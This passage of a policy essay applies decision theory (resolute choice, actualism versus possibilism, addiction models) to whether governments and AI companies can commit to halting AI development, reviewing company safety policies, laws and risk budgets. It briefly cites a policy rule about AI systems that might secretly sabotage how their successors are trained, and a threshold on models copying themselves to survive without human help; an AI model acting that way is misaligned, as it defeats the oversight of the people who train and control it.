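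The economist Peter Hammond analysed backward reasoning in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). In one of his examples, a potential addict would most like to take a drug for a while and then quit, would next prefer never to take it, and least wants to take it for life. Once on the drug, this person will want to continue. A naive person therefore becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never starts.

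If the drug were certain to run out, making lifelong use impossible, the same sophisticated person would start taking it. The option of lifelong use, which they never choose, therefore determines which of the other two they pick, and no single ranking of the three outcomes explains both decisions. This oddity disappears when naive and sophisticated choosers pick the same plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which they do, even though tastes change. Nobody then revises the plan, so there is no later failure to worry about.

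In later work Hammond defended the idea that a choice should depend only on the outcomes still available, not on how the chooser got there. Decision theorists often call this separability, and it is the main point on which he and the philosopher Edward McClennen disagree.

### McClennen's case for keeping to a plan

McClennen rejects separability in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He accepts that sophisticated choosers avoid the worst traps, but points out that they make sacrifices to do so. Ulysses has to be tied up, and the potential addict gives up a pleasure that would have been harmless in moderation. Resolute choosers fit their present choice to the plan they adopted earlier, so they can have the best outcome without these sacrifices. If resolute people do better by their own standards, McClennen sees no reason to call them irrational.

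The usual objection to keeping to a plan is that it can mean acting against one's present judgement. If I now think that going on is better, it is unclear why my earlier decision to stop should matter. Bratman describes the worry as being moved by the "dead hand of the past". Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the objection. As Andreou describes it, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon, which would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time comes. But by then you will have no reason to drink, and if you know this at midnight, you can hardly form the intention.

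McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational person who did well to adopt the plan would drink. Many others find that absurd. A government could face a similar puzzle if voters agreed to five years of AI development only because it sincerely intended to stop afterwards. Once the five years were over, it would already have benefited from their consent.

Gauthier's test for when to keep your word compares how well you will do by keeping it with how well you would have done if you had never given it. He developed the test for David Hume's example of two farmers whose fields ripen at different times. Each would gain if they helped each other, but whoever gets help first will have no selfish reason to return it, so neither helps. A farmer who applies Gauthier's test will return the help, because both farmers do better that way than if each harvests alone.

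Suppose a government began developing AI on the understanding that it would stop, and now values continuing at 9, stopping at 7 and never having begun at 6. Under this test it should keep its word even though it would rather continue, because stopping is still better than never having begun. If society's dependence on AI then reduces the value of stopping to 4, the test no longer requires the government to stop. Gauthier's kind of resolve therefore fails when stopping becomes too painful, which is when the government most needs resolve to carry out its original plan.

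Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, raises a deeper problem, using the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a television series and then wants to watch another. The farmers' preferences stay the same, so both can agree on which way of deciding serves them best. But the viewer's preferences change after the first episode, and the best way of deciding by the new standard is one that allows a second. Gauthier can't claim that resolve is the better strategy without favouring the earlier standard over the later one.

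Thoma thinks the more promising response is to deny that people's preferences at the moment of choice always reflect what they really care about. If the viewer cares throughout about getting some work done, stopping after one episode is the better choice, even without an earlier plan to justify it. A later government that continues only because an election is near may likewise be acting against what it really cares about. A government that continues because hospitals would otherwise close has a better excuse, since its predecessor might have done the same in its place.

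### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers approach the question through an example that Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) first described in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that the professor accepts and writes the review, and the second best is that the professor declines and somebody else writes it. But if the professor accepts, the professor will keep putting the review off and never write it, even though nothing prevents the professor from doing so.

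Actualists judge an act by what would actually follow from it, so they think the professor ought to decline. Possibilists think the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action the professor can carry out.

A government that could develop AI safely for a while and then stop, but would not stop, is in the professor's position. Actualists would tell it not to begin, while possibilists would tell it to begin and then stop, and would blame it for continuing. Possibilism therefore permits the government to start, even though it seems the stricter view because it accepts no excuses.

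Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they also think the professor ought to accept and write. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they admit that the professor can't do this and also decline. They reply that the professor can still do everything required. If the professor accepted and then wrote the review, it would be false that accepting leads to no review, so the professor would have had no duty to decline. In the same way, a government that developed AI and then did stop would have done nothing wrong by starting. But this reply is little help to a government that has to decide beforehand whether to start.

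The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a case in which a student will get no job and commit suicide if a professor accepts a task and then doesn't do it. Possibilists still hold that the professor ought to accept, but they soften this by adding a conditional duty to decline, given that the professor won't do the work.

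Possibilists also agree with actualists about what an adviser should say. The possibilist Fred Feldman argues that advisers, too, must do the best they can, which may mean giving advice that is strictly false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what you say, you should say "left". On either view, then, an adviser who is sure that a government won't stop should tell it not to begin. The two sides disagree mostly about what the government may say in its own defence.

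One objection to actualism is that it seems to let people escape duties by having a bad character. In an extreme example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today, at least if they consider only today's options. A government could defend a dangerous programme in the same way, by pointing out that it would otherwise start a worse one.

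Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, but he will give only if he spends tonight reading about poverty. Possibilists allow him to play, because he is able to give tomorrow either way. Actualists require him to read. Similarly, actualists would require a government that expects to be weak later to do something about that now, while possibilists could let it rely on being strong later, even though it won't be.

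### Which failures count as given

In the 1978 paper that introduced the professor, Goldman also suggests a test that avoids both kinds of leniency. She asks whether a person who wanted now to do something later would in fact do it. The professor can't cite laziness as a reason to decline if a firm decision today would be enough to make them write the review, but the failure counts as given if they would fail whatever they decided today. Philosophers who develop this idea, known as securitists, count only the future acts that a person can secure now.

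This fits the murderer, who presumably could decide today to kill nobody on either day. It also fits a government that controls its whole programme for the next six months. If a firm decision now would stop the programme in June, the government can't use its own failure in June to justify anything. But its present resolve may have very little effect if others will make the decision in ten years.

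Most writers on Procrastinate assume that there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for agents whose future choices are still open. For a government, a probability is more realistic than a fact. With the values 10, 6 and 2, development is worth more than leaving the technology alone only if a later stop is more likely than not. Suppose the chance of stopping is now 30 per cent, but the government could raise it to 60 per cent by making a serious effort this year. Development is then worth 4.4 without the effort and 6.8 with it, so the government should make the effort and develop. If it refuses to make the effort, it should not develop, but it can't attribute the low chance of stopping to bad luck.

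Timmerman and Yishai Cohen would describe this refusal with two kinds of "ought". On their hybrid view, a person is morally obliged to do the best they can, but what they practically ought to do depends on their shortcomings and may even be a wrong act that prevents a worse one later. In the practical sense, a government that can't trust itself should leave AI alone, though one can still criticize it for being untrustworthy. This seems the most sensible way to treat the snowball argument. Cappelen and colleagues need to forecast what later decision-makers will do, and they can use that forecast without excusing anyone.

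### When pessimism argues against stopping

Forecasts of failure don't always support caution. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) models a person who decides each period whether to consume an addictive product. In the simplest case, consuming now lowers the person's well-being in the next period by ρ (rho), and by a further σ (sigma) if they abstain in that period, because withdrawal hurts. The person gives each later period δ (delta) times the weight of the one before, and also multiplies everything after the present by β (beta), which measures impatience. They consume now if today's pleasure is at least βδ times the future loss.

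That loss depends on what the person expects to do later. In an invented example, ρ = 10, σ = 40, δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and the later pleasure of consuming is *x* = 4.6 in each period.

| What the person expects | Future cost of consuming now | Consumes now if the pleasure is at least |
|---|---|---|
| To abstain later whatever happens now | ρ + σ = 50 | 22.5 |
| To consume later whatever happens now | ρ = 10 | 4.5 |
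| To consume later only if they consume now | (ρ − *x*)/(1 − δ) = 54 | 24.3 |

If today's pleasure is 23, a naive person consumes, wrongly expecting to abstain later. Someone who sees that consuming would start a lifelong habit abstains. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the incentive effect, and it matches the snowball argument. But under the pessimism effect, someone who expects to become addicted anyway consumes even for a pleasure of 5, because abstaining today saves only 10.

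A government that expects its successors to continue AI development regardless of what it does is like the pessimist. By pausing, it would give up a year of benefits and hardly change the future. A government that expects its successors to stop regardless also has less reason to stop now, because this year's work won't lead to many more dangerous years. Foresight is a reason to stop early mainly when later governments might either continue or stop, and today's choice affects which they do.

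Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. With the numbers above, a later self who is not yet addicted will consume if they think addiction is inevitable, since 4.6 is more than 4.5, but will abstain if they think abstaining will last, since 4.6 is far below 24.3. The same tastes therefore support both forecasts. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule out the hopeful one by assuming a long but finite life. The person consumes in the last period because there is nothing left to lose, consumes in the period before because they expect this, and so on back to the first. A state has no known last year, so it has less reason to dismiss the hopeful forecast on these grounds.

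O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that later failure is often inevitable. Temptation is usually greatest in youth, and a person who expects to lose interest eventually has good reason to hold out until then. If the desire for more powerful AI is also temporary, a few years' delay may be worth much more than a pessimist thinks.

### "Someone else will build it"

The pessimistic government reasons much like a company that says someone else will build a dangerous system if it doesn't. This argument is sometimes sound. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work harder, so the weapons will arrive sooner. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because it matters to people what they themselves do. But someone who cares only about how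 many weapons there will be should want George to accept.

The argument is right about consequences when others would fully replace whatever one holds back, at least as dangerously, and one's restraint would not influence them. Full replacement is probably rare. Suppose a leading company's withdrawal would set the field back ten months, but its rivals could recover seven of those months by hiring its staff. The company could then use the argument to excuse seven months of progress, but it would be responsible for the other three.

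Small effects can matter a great deal when the harm is human extinction. If a pause lowers the chance of continued development by one percentage point, and that development carries a 6 per cent risk of extinction, the pause reduces the risk by 0.06 percentage points. In a population of 8 billion, that means 4.8 million fewer expected deaths. The reduction is far below a 1 per cent trigger, so a precautionary principle that limits added risk would not require the pause, but an economist who compares costs and benefits might well support it.

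Saying "it will happen anyway" becomes an evasion when the speaker helps to make it true. A smoker who says "I'll smoke tomorrow anyway" may be predicting accurately, but the smoker will also make tomorrow's decision. By Goldman's test, the prediction is an excuse only if no decision today could prevent the smoking. Three companies that each say the other two will carry on are in a similar position. Each may be right about the others, but they could all stop together, so a company that has never asked the others about stopping hasn't shown that it has no choice.

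The choice of what to compare an option with can also hide evasion. Jackson and Pargetter think we should decide whether someone ought to do something by comparing it with what they would do instead. Suppose someone could go to work, gamble at home or kill somebody, and would kill somebody if they didn't gamble. On this view, they ought to gamble, though Jackson and Pargetter add that among all three options they ought to go to work. Ralph Wedgwood objects that the better option should count from the start. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) treats this as a disagreement about words, since everybody agrees which option is best. Public debate is less careful about including every option. A minister who says that a national AI programme is safer than leaving the work to a reckless rival may be right, but may still have left out the option of an agreement with that rival.

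### Successive governments are not one person

Possibilists judge an act by the best course that the agent can carry out. Professor Procrastinate will be the same person when the review is due, but a government that begins developing AI may be out of office when the time comes to stop. This weakens the possibilist case for starting, because the present government can't make its successor's decisions. Its position is closer to that of the friend who gives advice, and even possibilists want the friend to take the professor's laziness into account.

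The complaint that actualism excuses people's failures is also much weaker when the failures are someone else's. If I plan around my own weakness, I may be excusing something I could change, but planning around another person's is usually just realistic. A careful driver allows for drunk drivers without approving of them. So a government should take its successors' likely failures as given, except where it can influence them, but it should not take failures within its own term as given.

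States keep treaties and repay debts that earlier governments took on, sometimes for decades, so one could answer that the state is the real agent and seems capable of something like resolve. But states do this because courts, creditors and public expectations ensure that breaking a predecessor's word would harm a new government. In McClennen's terms, that looks more like Ulysses' rope than resolute choice, because the new government has its own reasons to comply, and states do break their promises when those reasons are weak. McClennen's argument that resolute people do better by their own standards is also harder to apply to states, because the government that exercises restraint may get none of the credit or benefit.

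### Rival states

Countries don't share institutions that could hold them to a common plan. Cappelen and colleagues concede that a ban in Europe alone would hardly change the total danger, but they treat this as a practical difficulty. Yet individual countries would have to apply the precautionary principle. The snowball argument Cappelen and colleagues make is about what happens when "humanity" continues to develop AI, so it can be true of humanity as a whole but false of each individual country.

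In this example, two countries, A and B, must each either develop AI this year or pause. The table gives three possible sets of values for B, which include both its gains and its share of the danger.

| | If A pauses, B gets | If A develops, B gets | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fears falling behind | 6 for pausing, 5 for developing | 1 for pausing, 3 for developing | Copies A |
| B wants the lead in any case | 6 for pausing, 7 for developing | 1 for pausing, 3 for developing | Develops whatever A does |
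| B is content to buy A's systems | 6 for pausing, 7 for developing | 4 for pausing, 3 for developing | Does the opposite of A |

In the first row, A's development causes B's. If a year of development in A raises the chance that anyone continues from 20 to 90 per cent, and continued development carries a 6 per cent risk, A's indirect risk is 4.2 percentage points. Rivalry strengthens the snowball argument here because A's development also leads others to develop. In the second row, B's development doesn't depend on A. A year of development in A might then raise the chance only from 97 to 99 per cent, for an indirect risk of 0.12 percentage points. Cappelen and colleagues describe this situation for Europe, and in it "someone else will" is largely true. In the last row, a pause by A would lead B to start developing. If B is also less careful, the pause could make the world more dangerous.

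Europe's position depends on what its ban covers. If it closes only European laboratories, the concession seems right. But the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and a ban on exporting those machines could slow other countries down. Those countries might also respond by building their own machines faster.

Even when both countries have the values in the first row, they may fail to stop. Each gets 6 if both pause and 3 if both develop. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 6*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and developing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Pausing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Two countries that would both prefer to stop may therefore both continue because neither trusts the other enough. Each then correctly predicts that its rival will build AI anyway,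 because the rival is acting on the same prediction.

Countries deal with each other year after year, so each could pause AI development on condition that the other paused the year before. Hume's farmers could help each other on similar terms if they expected many more harvests. This works only while each side can still respond to a betrayal. If one more year of development would give a country a lead that its rival could never make up, that year is like the last harvest, and the rival has little reason to trust the country to pause.

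One country's dependence on AI can also lead another to stop pausing. Suppose two countries, A and B, both start with the values in the first row and have been pausing. A then comes to rely so heavily on its existing AI industry that a joint pause is worth only 4 to it instead of 6. Developing while B pauses is still worth 5, so A will develop. B doesn't depend on AI at all, but it now gets 1 for pausing and 3 for developing, so it develops too. A ends up with 3 instead of the 4 it would have had from a joint pause, and B falls from 6 to 3.

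## Can a limit be set in time and kept?

Two countries that each develop AI because they expect the other to do so could both stop if they agreed on a limit and trusted it to hold. A limit would also help a government that expects its successors to carry on too long. If the argument about indirect risk is right, such a limit has to pass three tests:

1. It judges a whole series of choices together, and counts how each choice makes later ones more likely.
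2. It takes effect before the point of no return.
3. It binds later decision-makers who would rather continue.

No existing rule on AI passes all three, although some come close on one of them.

### What company safety frameworks add up

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their systems. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The early frameworks resembled a precautionary principle with a trigger. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to put specified safeguards in place or stop.

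These frameworks usually assess one model at a time. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for instance, OpenAI tests each major new system for a list of dangerous abilities. It could approve twenty systems in a row, each within the limit, without adding up their risks.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models together, and on any internal models that pose significant further risks. But each report describes the risk at the time of publication, and the company doesn't have to keep a running total. It commits to avoiding lasting changes to its safeguards that would significantly increase the risk described in a report. A 10 per cent rise might not seem significant, but if ten reports in a row each allowed one, the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high.

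One part of the policy does count a kind of indirect risk. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", for instance by secretly manipulating how a company trains their successors. More systems fall under this rule as people come to rely on more of them. But the rule covers only what a misbehaving system might do, so it doesn't apply if people become so dependent on well-behaved systems that they can't stop developing more dangerous ones.

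The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also has a threshold with a fixed baseline. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the price, or if automation plausibly doubles the speed of AI progress. It measures that doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Progress that speeds up only slightly each year will therefore still reach the threshold eventually.

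### What rivals do to a fixed trigger

Both companies allow for rivals being less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. It must then compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report if this argument plays a major role.

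Suppose five companies together create a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe. If any one of them stopped, the others would take over most of its work, so the risk would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. A 1 per cent limit on the total risk would stop all five. But if each company counts only the risk it adds, it finds 0.2 points, which is below the limit, and continues. The five estimates add up to 1 point, so the other 2 points of risk are missing from every company's analysis.

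Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a voluntary limit is hardest to keep. The promise also lapses once the company no longer believes its lead is significant. A company six months ahead might lose its lead by waiting, and then be free to continue whether or not it had solved the safety problem.

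### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it declined to follow alone.

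Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The thresholds had also proved difficult to apply. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the models were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models tend to appear before such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest security measures.

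One of Anthropic's thresholds was for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, before any model had clearly reached the threshold, the company dropped it in its new policy and kept a higher one.

Earlier versions of the policy already contained an escape clause. As Williams and Freund describe it, the original clause applied only to an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached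 a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop.

They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a report that admits high risk but justifies the release will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter, director of METR, which evaluates AI systems. He welcomed the more open reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises so gradually that nothing prompts the company to stop.

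Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The old policy was only weakly binding, though, because the board could change it. Like a sophisticated chooser, Anthropic foresaw that it would not keep its plan. Such a chooser then looks for a more binding commitment or stops earlier. Anthropic rejected stopping unilaterally because it believed that this would make the world less safe.

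The episode is only weak evidence for the snowball effect, because Anthropic mostly blamed its rivals and the political climate, not its customers' dependence on AI. But the episode does show that a limit can fail the third test years before a point of no return, simply because the people it binds can change it.

### Slowing down without a fixed limit

Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the industry to slow down. In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed a legal speed limit on AI research. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

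Anthropic has also delayed its newest model by six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes this as a delay in training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay in release. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January.

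These measures would probably gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of each on the date when AI fully automates AI research:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 months |
| 14 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks |
| One six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days |

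Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues during it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

A waiting period is easier to verify than a risk threshold, because an inspector can check whether 14 days have passed without first determining how dangerous the model is. But it slows development without limiting the total amount of it. Reaching the point of no return two months later helps a society only if it uses those months to reduce the danger or make stopping easier.

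### What the laws judge

Laws could bind companies more firmly than their own policies do. The next table applies the tests to three laws and one bill.

| Law or bill | What it judges as a unit | Response to growing dependence | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly a single model or incident | None | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly a single model or incident | None | The state legislature |
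| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | One general-purpose model | Some, through the number of users | EU lawmakers; the Commission can adjust parts |
| The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All development of superintelligent AI | None directly, though an early ban could prevent it | Congress |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition leaves out Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which many small disruptions weaken society until it collapses.

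SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives legal force to some promises that used to be voluntary. But each developer writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban, which was the part of the bill closest to a precautionary principle.

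The EU comes closest to responding to wide use. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the number of business users can help bring a model into that category. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code directs them to consider whether a risk grows with the model's reach, could set off further risks or would be hard to reverse.

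Kolt and colleagues nevertheless criticize the Act's definition of systemic risk because it covers "reasonably foreseeable" harms and largely ignores the unpredictable ways failures spread. The definition also misses dependence that is spread across many small models. If a thousand hospitals each depended on a different one, society could find it very hard to give up AI even though no single model had many users.

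Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the widest scope. Reason reports that it would also pause advanced development and outlaw any system with any of a list of "precursor" traits. Listing precursors is a sensible way to act early, because the ban takes effect before the dangerous ability exists. Its success depends on whether these traits appear before people rely on systems that have them. Reason objects that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If so, users would have to give up things they already have, which makes the ban much harder to pass. A shorter list would meet less resistance but might trigger the ban too late.

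No Congress can prevent a later one from repealing its laws. But repeal requires the agreement of both houses and usually of the president, whereas a president can revoke an executive order alone. President Biden's order on AI safety lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it.

### A duty that already exists

Governments may be bound to act even without a new law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law. They say this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

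The right to life might also give a reason to judge the whole series of AI systems together, a choice of scope that the precautionary principle leaves open. Druzin and colleagues don't make this argument, but one could argue that the right belongs to a person, who faces the combined danger of every system and every year of development. A state that protects people from each system separately may still fail to protect them from the total danger.

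The duty is less useful for deciding when to stop. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, and a duty to reduce a risk doesn't set a point at which development must end. A government could claim to meet the duty by funding safety research. The duty would outlast any particular government, but no international court could make a major power give up AI against its will.

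### Carbon budgets and stress tests

Climate policy has a rule for harm that builds up. Because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, scientists can estimate how much more the world can emit before reaching a given temperature. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit 500 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 degrees of warming. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last twelve and a half years.

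A carbon budget passes the test of scope because it counts every tonne, no matter who emits it or when. An official can't reset the count each year, since last year's carbon dioxide is still in the air.

Britain turned this idea into law with the Climate Change Act of 2008. The government sets a limit on emissions for each five-year period about twelve years in advance, after advice from an independent committee. This gives industry time to adapt and prevents ministers from waiting until a limit is about to take effect to decide how strict it should be. Britain kept within the first three limits. The Act passed with support from all the main parties, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it. It has lasted longer than most AI policies are likely to, but it still depends on later governments to keep it in place.

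Bank stress tests address a different part of the problem by measuring how fragile a system has become. In its 2025 test, the US Federal Reserve calculated how much 22 large banks would lose if unemployment rose to 10 per cent and house prices fell by a third. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold, whether or not a crisis follows.

Such tests can miss the danger they are supposed to find. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test. Four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test had used too mild a scenario, and a test for AI could easily have the same flaw, since its designers would have to imagine a crisis nobody has seen.

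A stress test for AI could measure how hard it would be to stop using AI, as well as how dangerous AI is. A regulator could base the test on the trial days without AI that were suggested earlier. Hospitals, banks and power companies that could not cope would have to train staff or maintain a backup, much as a bank that fails a financial stress test has to raise capital. The test would warn of a point of no return, and these requirements would move that point further away by keeping it practical to stop.

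### How a risk budget for AI would work

A government could combine these ideas in a risk budget. It would choose a starting date and a maximum total risk, subtract the risk from each year of development, and stop when nothing was left. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the budget is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and experts think each year of development carries a direct risk of between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent. A cautious government counts 0.2 points against the budget each year, so the budget will last five years. After three years it has used 0.6 points. Better evidence then shows that the yearly risk has been 0.1 per cent all along. The government corrects the total to 0.3 points, and the remaining 0.7 will last another seven years. If the evidence had instead shown a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, the corrected total would be 0.9 points, and the government would have to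 stop development within about four months.

In both cases the government changes its estimate of the risk but keeps the limit and the starting date. It can learn from experience without the usual temptation to ignore the years it has already survived.

This account still leaves out dependence. The government could include the indirect risk in the running total, as in the earlier version with a fixed baseline, or set a separate limit on how hard it may become to stop. In the earlier six-year example, the chance that development would continue after a pause was 70 per cent in the fourth year and 88 per cent in the fifth. With a limit of 75 per cent, the government has to refuse development in the fourth year, while the figure is still below the limit, because by the time the figure exceeds it, the government has already lost most of its ability to stop.

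To run such a budget, officials would have to estimate the direct risk of each year, the risk of continued development, and the chance that an attempt to stop would fail. Officials can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel sales, but they have no similar way to calculate any of these. The risks of different AI systems also don't simply add up. Two systems with the same flaw may cause one catastrophe between them, and two systems that are harmless separately may become dangerous together.

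Officials could instead limit something they can count. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research over rules that block models with certain abilities. Computing power is much easier to measure than danger, but the same amount achieves more as researchers find more efficient methods. Anthropic gives the example of a period in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A cap that froze computing power would still leave the threefold gain from better methods, so it would have to become stricter over time to keep the same effect.

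Dependence also has measurable signs, such as the share of hospitals that have recently worked without AI, or the time a bank needs to replace a system. A government could act if these signs got steadily worse, even though they don't measure the chance that a society will stop. It would have to choose the signs in advance, because officials who want to continue could otherwise pick whichever sign looked best.

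### The case for adjustable rules

Any of these limits might be set at the wrong level. The first version of Anthropic's policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level specified, did not justify stricter safeguards, and made it a reason for further tests instead. A law with the same threshold would have forced companies to devote money and expert attention to the wrong problem until the legislature amended the law.

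Kolt and colleagues favour early action but doubt that anyone can write detailed rules for every situation in advance. They recommend rules that officials can revise as evidence comes in. Broad standards leave room for surprises. Lawmakers have usually given themselves some freedom to revise rules, but they seldom specify what evidence would justify a change.

Past mistakes suggest that regulators should worry more about acting too late than about acting unnecessarily. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee reviews 34 case studies of hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol, and finds only five in which governments took precautions. Decades often passed between the warning and the response. Another chapter of the report found that only four of 88 alleged cases of unnecessary regulation were genuine. The agency chose many of its case studies because they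 showed the harm of delay, so these counts don't measure how often each mistake happens. They also don't show that the next limit will be too loose.

Gee also describes three hazardous chemicals on which regulators acted promptly, after between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer or of lowered sperm counts. An adjustable rule works well when a few early injuries reveal the danger, but badly when the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself or comes too late for people to act on it.

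Freedom to adjust also weakens the limit. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance each year of wanting to lift a limit on AI. If a single vote is enough, the limit has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten years. If repeal takes votes in two consecutive years, and the votes are independent, the limit's chance rises to 92 per cent. In practice, a government that votes for repeal one year will probably do so again the next, so the second vote should come after an election.

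The law could let a regulator tighten the limit at once but require independent advice and a second vote to loosen it. The economists' irreversibility effect supports this difference, because a country whose limit is too strict can still choose to develop AI later, while one that has passed its point of no return cannot benefit from better evidence. The argument is weaker if the strict limit itself causes harm on the scale it was meant to prevent.

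A temporary limit may also become easier to keep. Switzerland's ban on genetically modified crops began in 2005 as a five-year measure, and parliament has repeatedly extended it. No Swiss farmer had come to depend on the crops, so each extension let farming continue as it was. A short ban on more powerful AI could work the same way if it began before people depended on the systems it covered.
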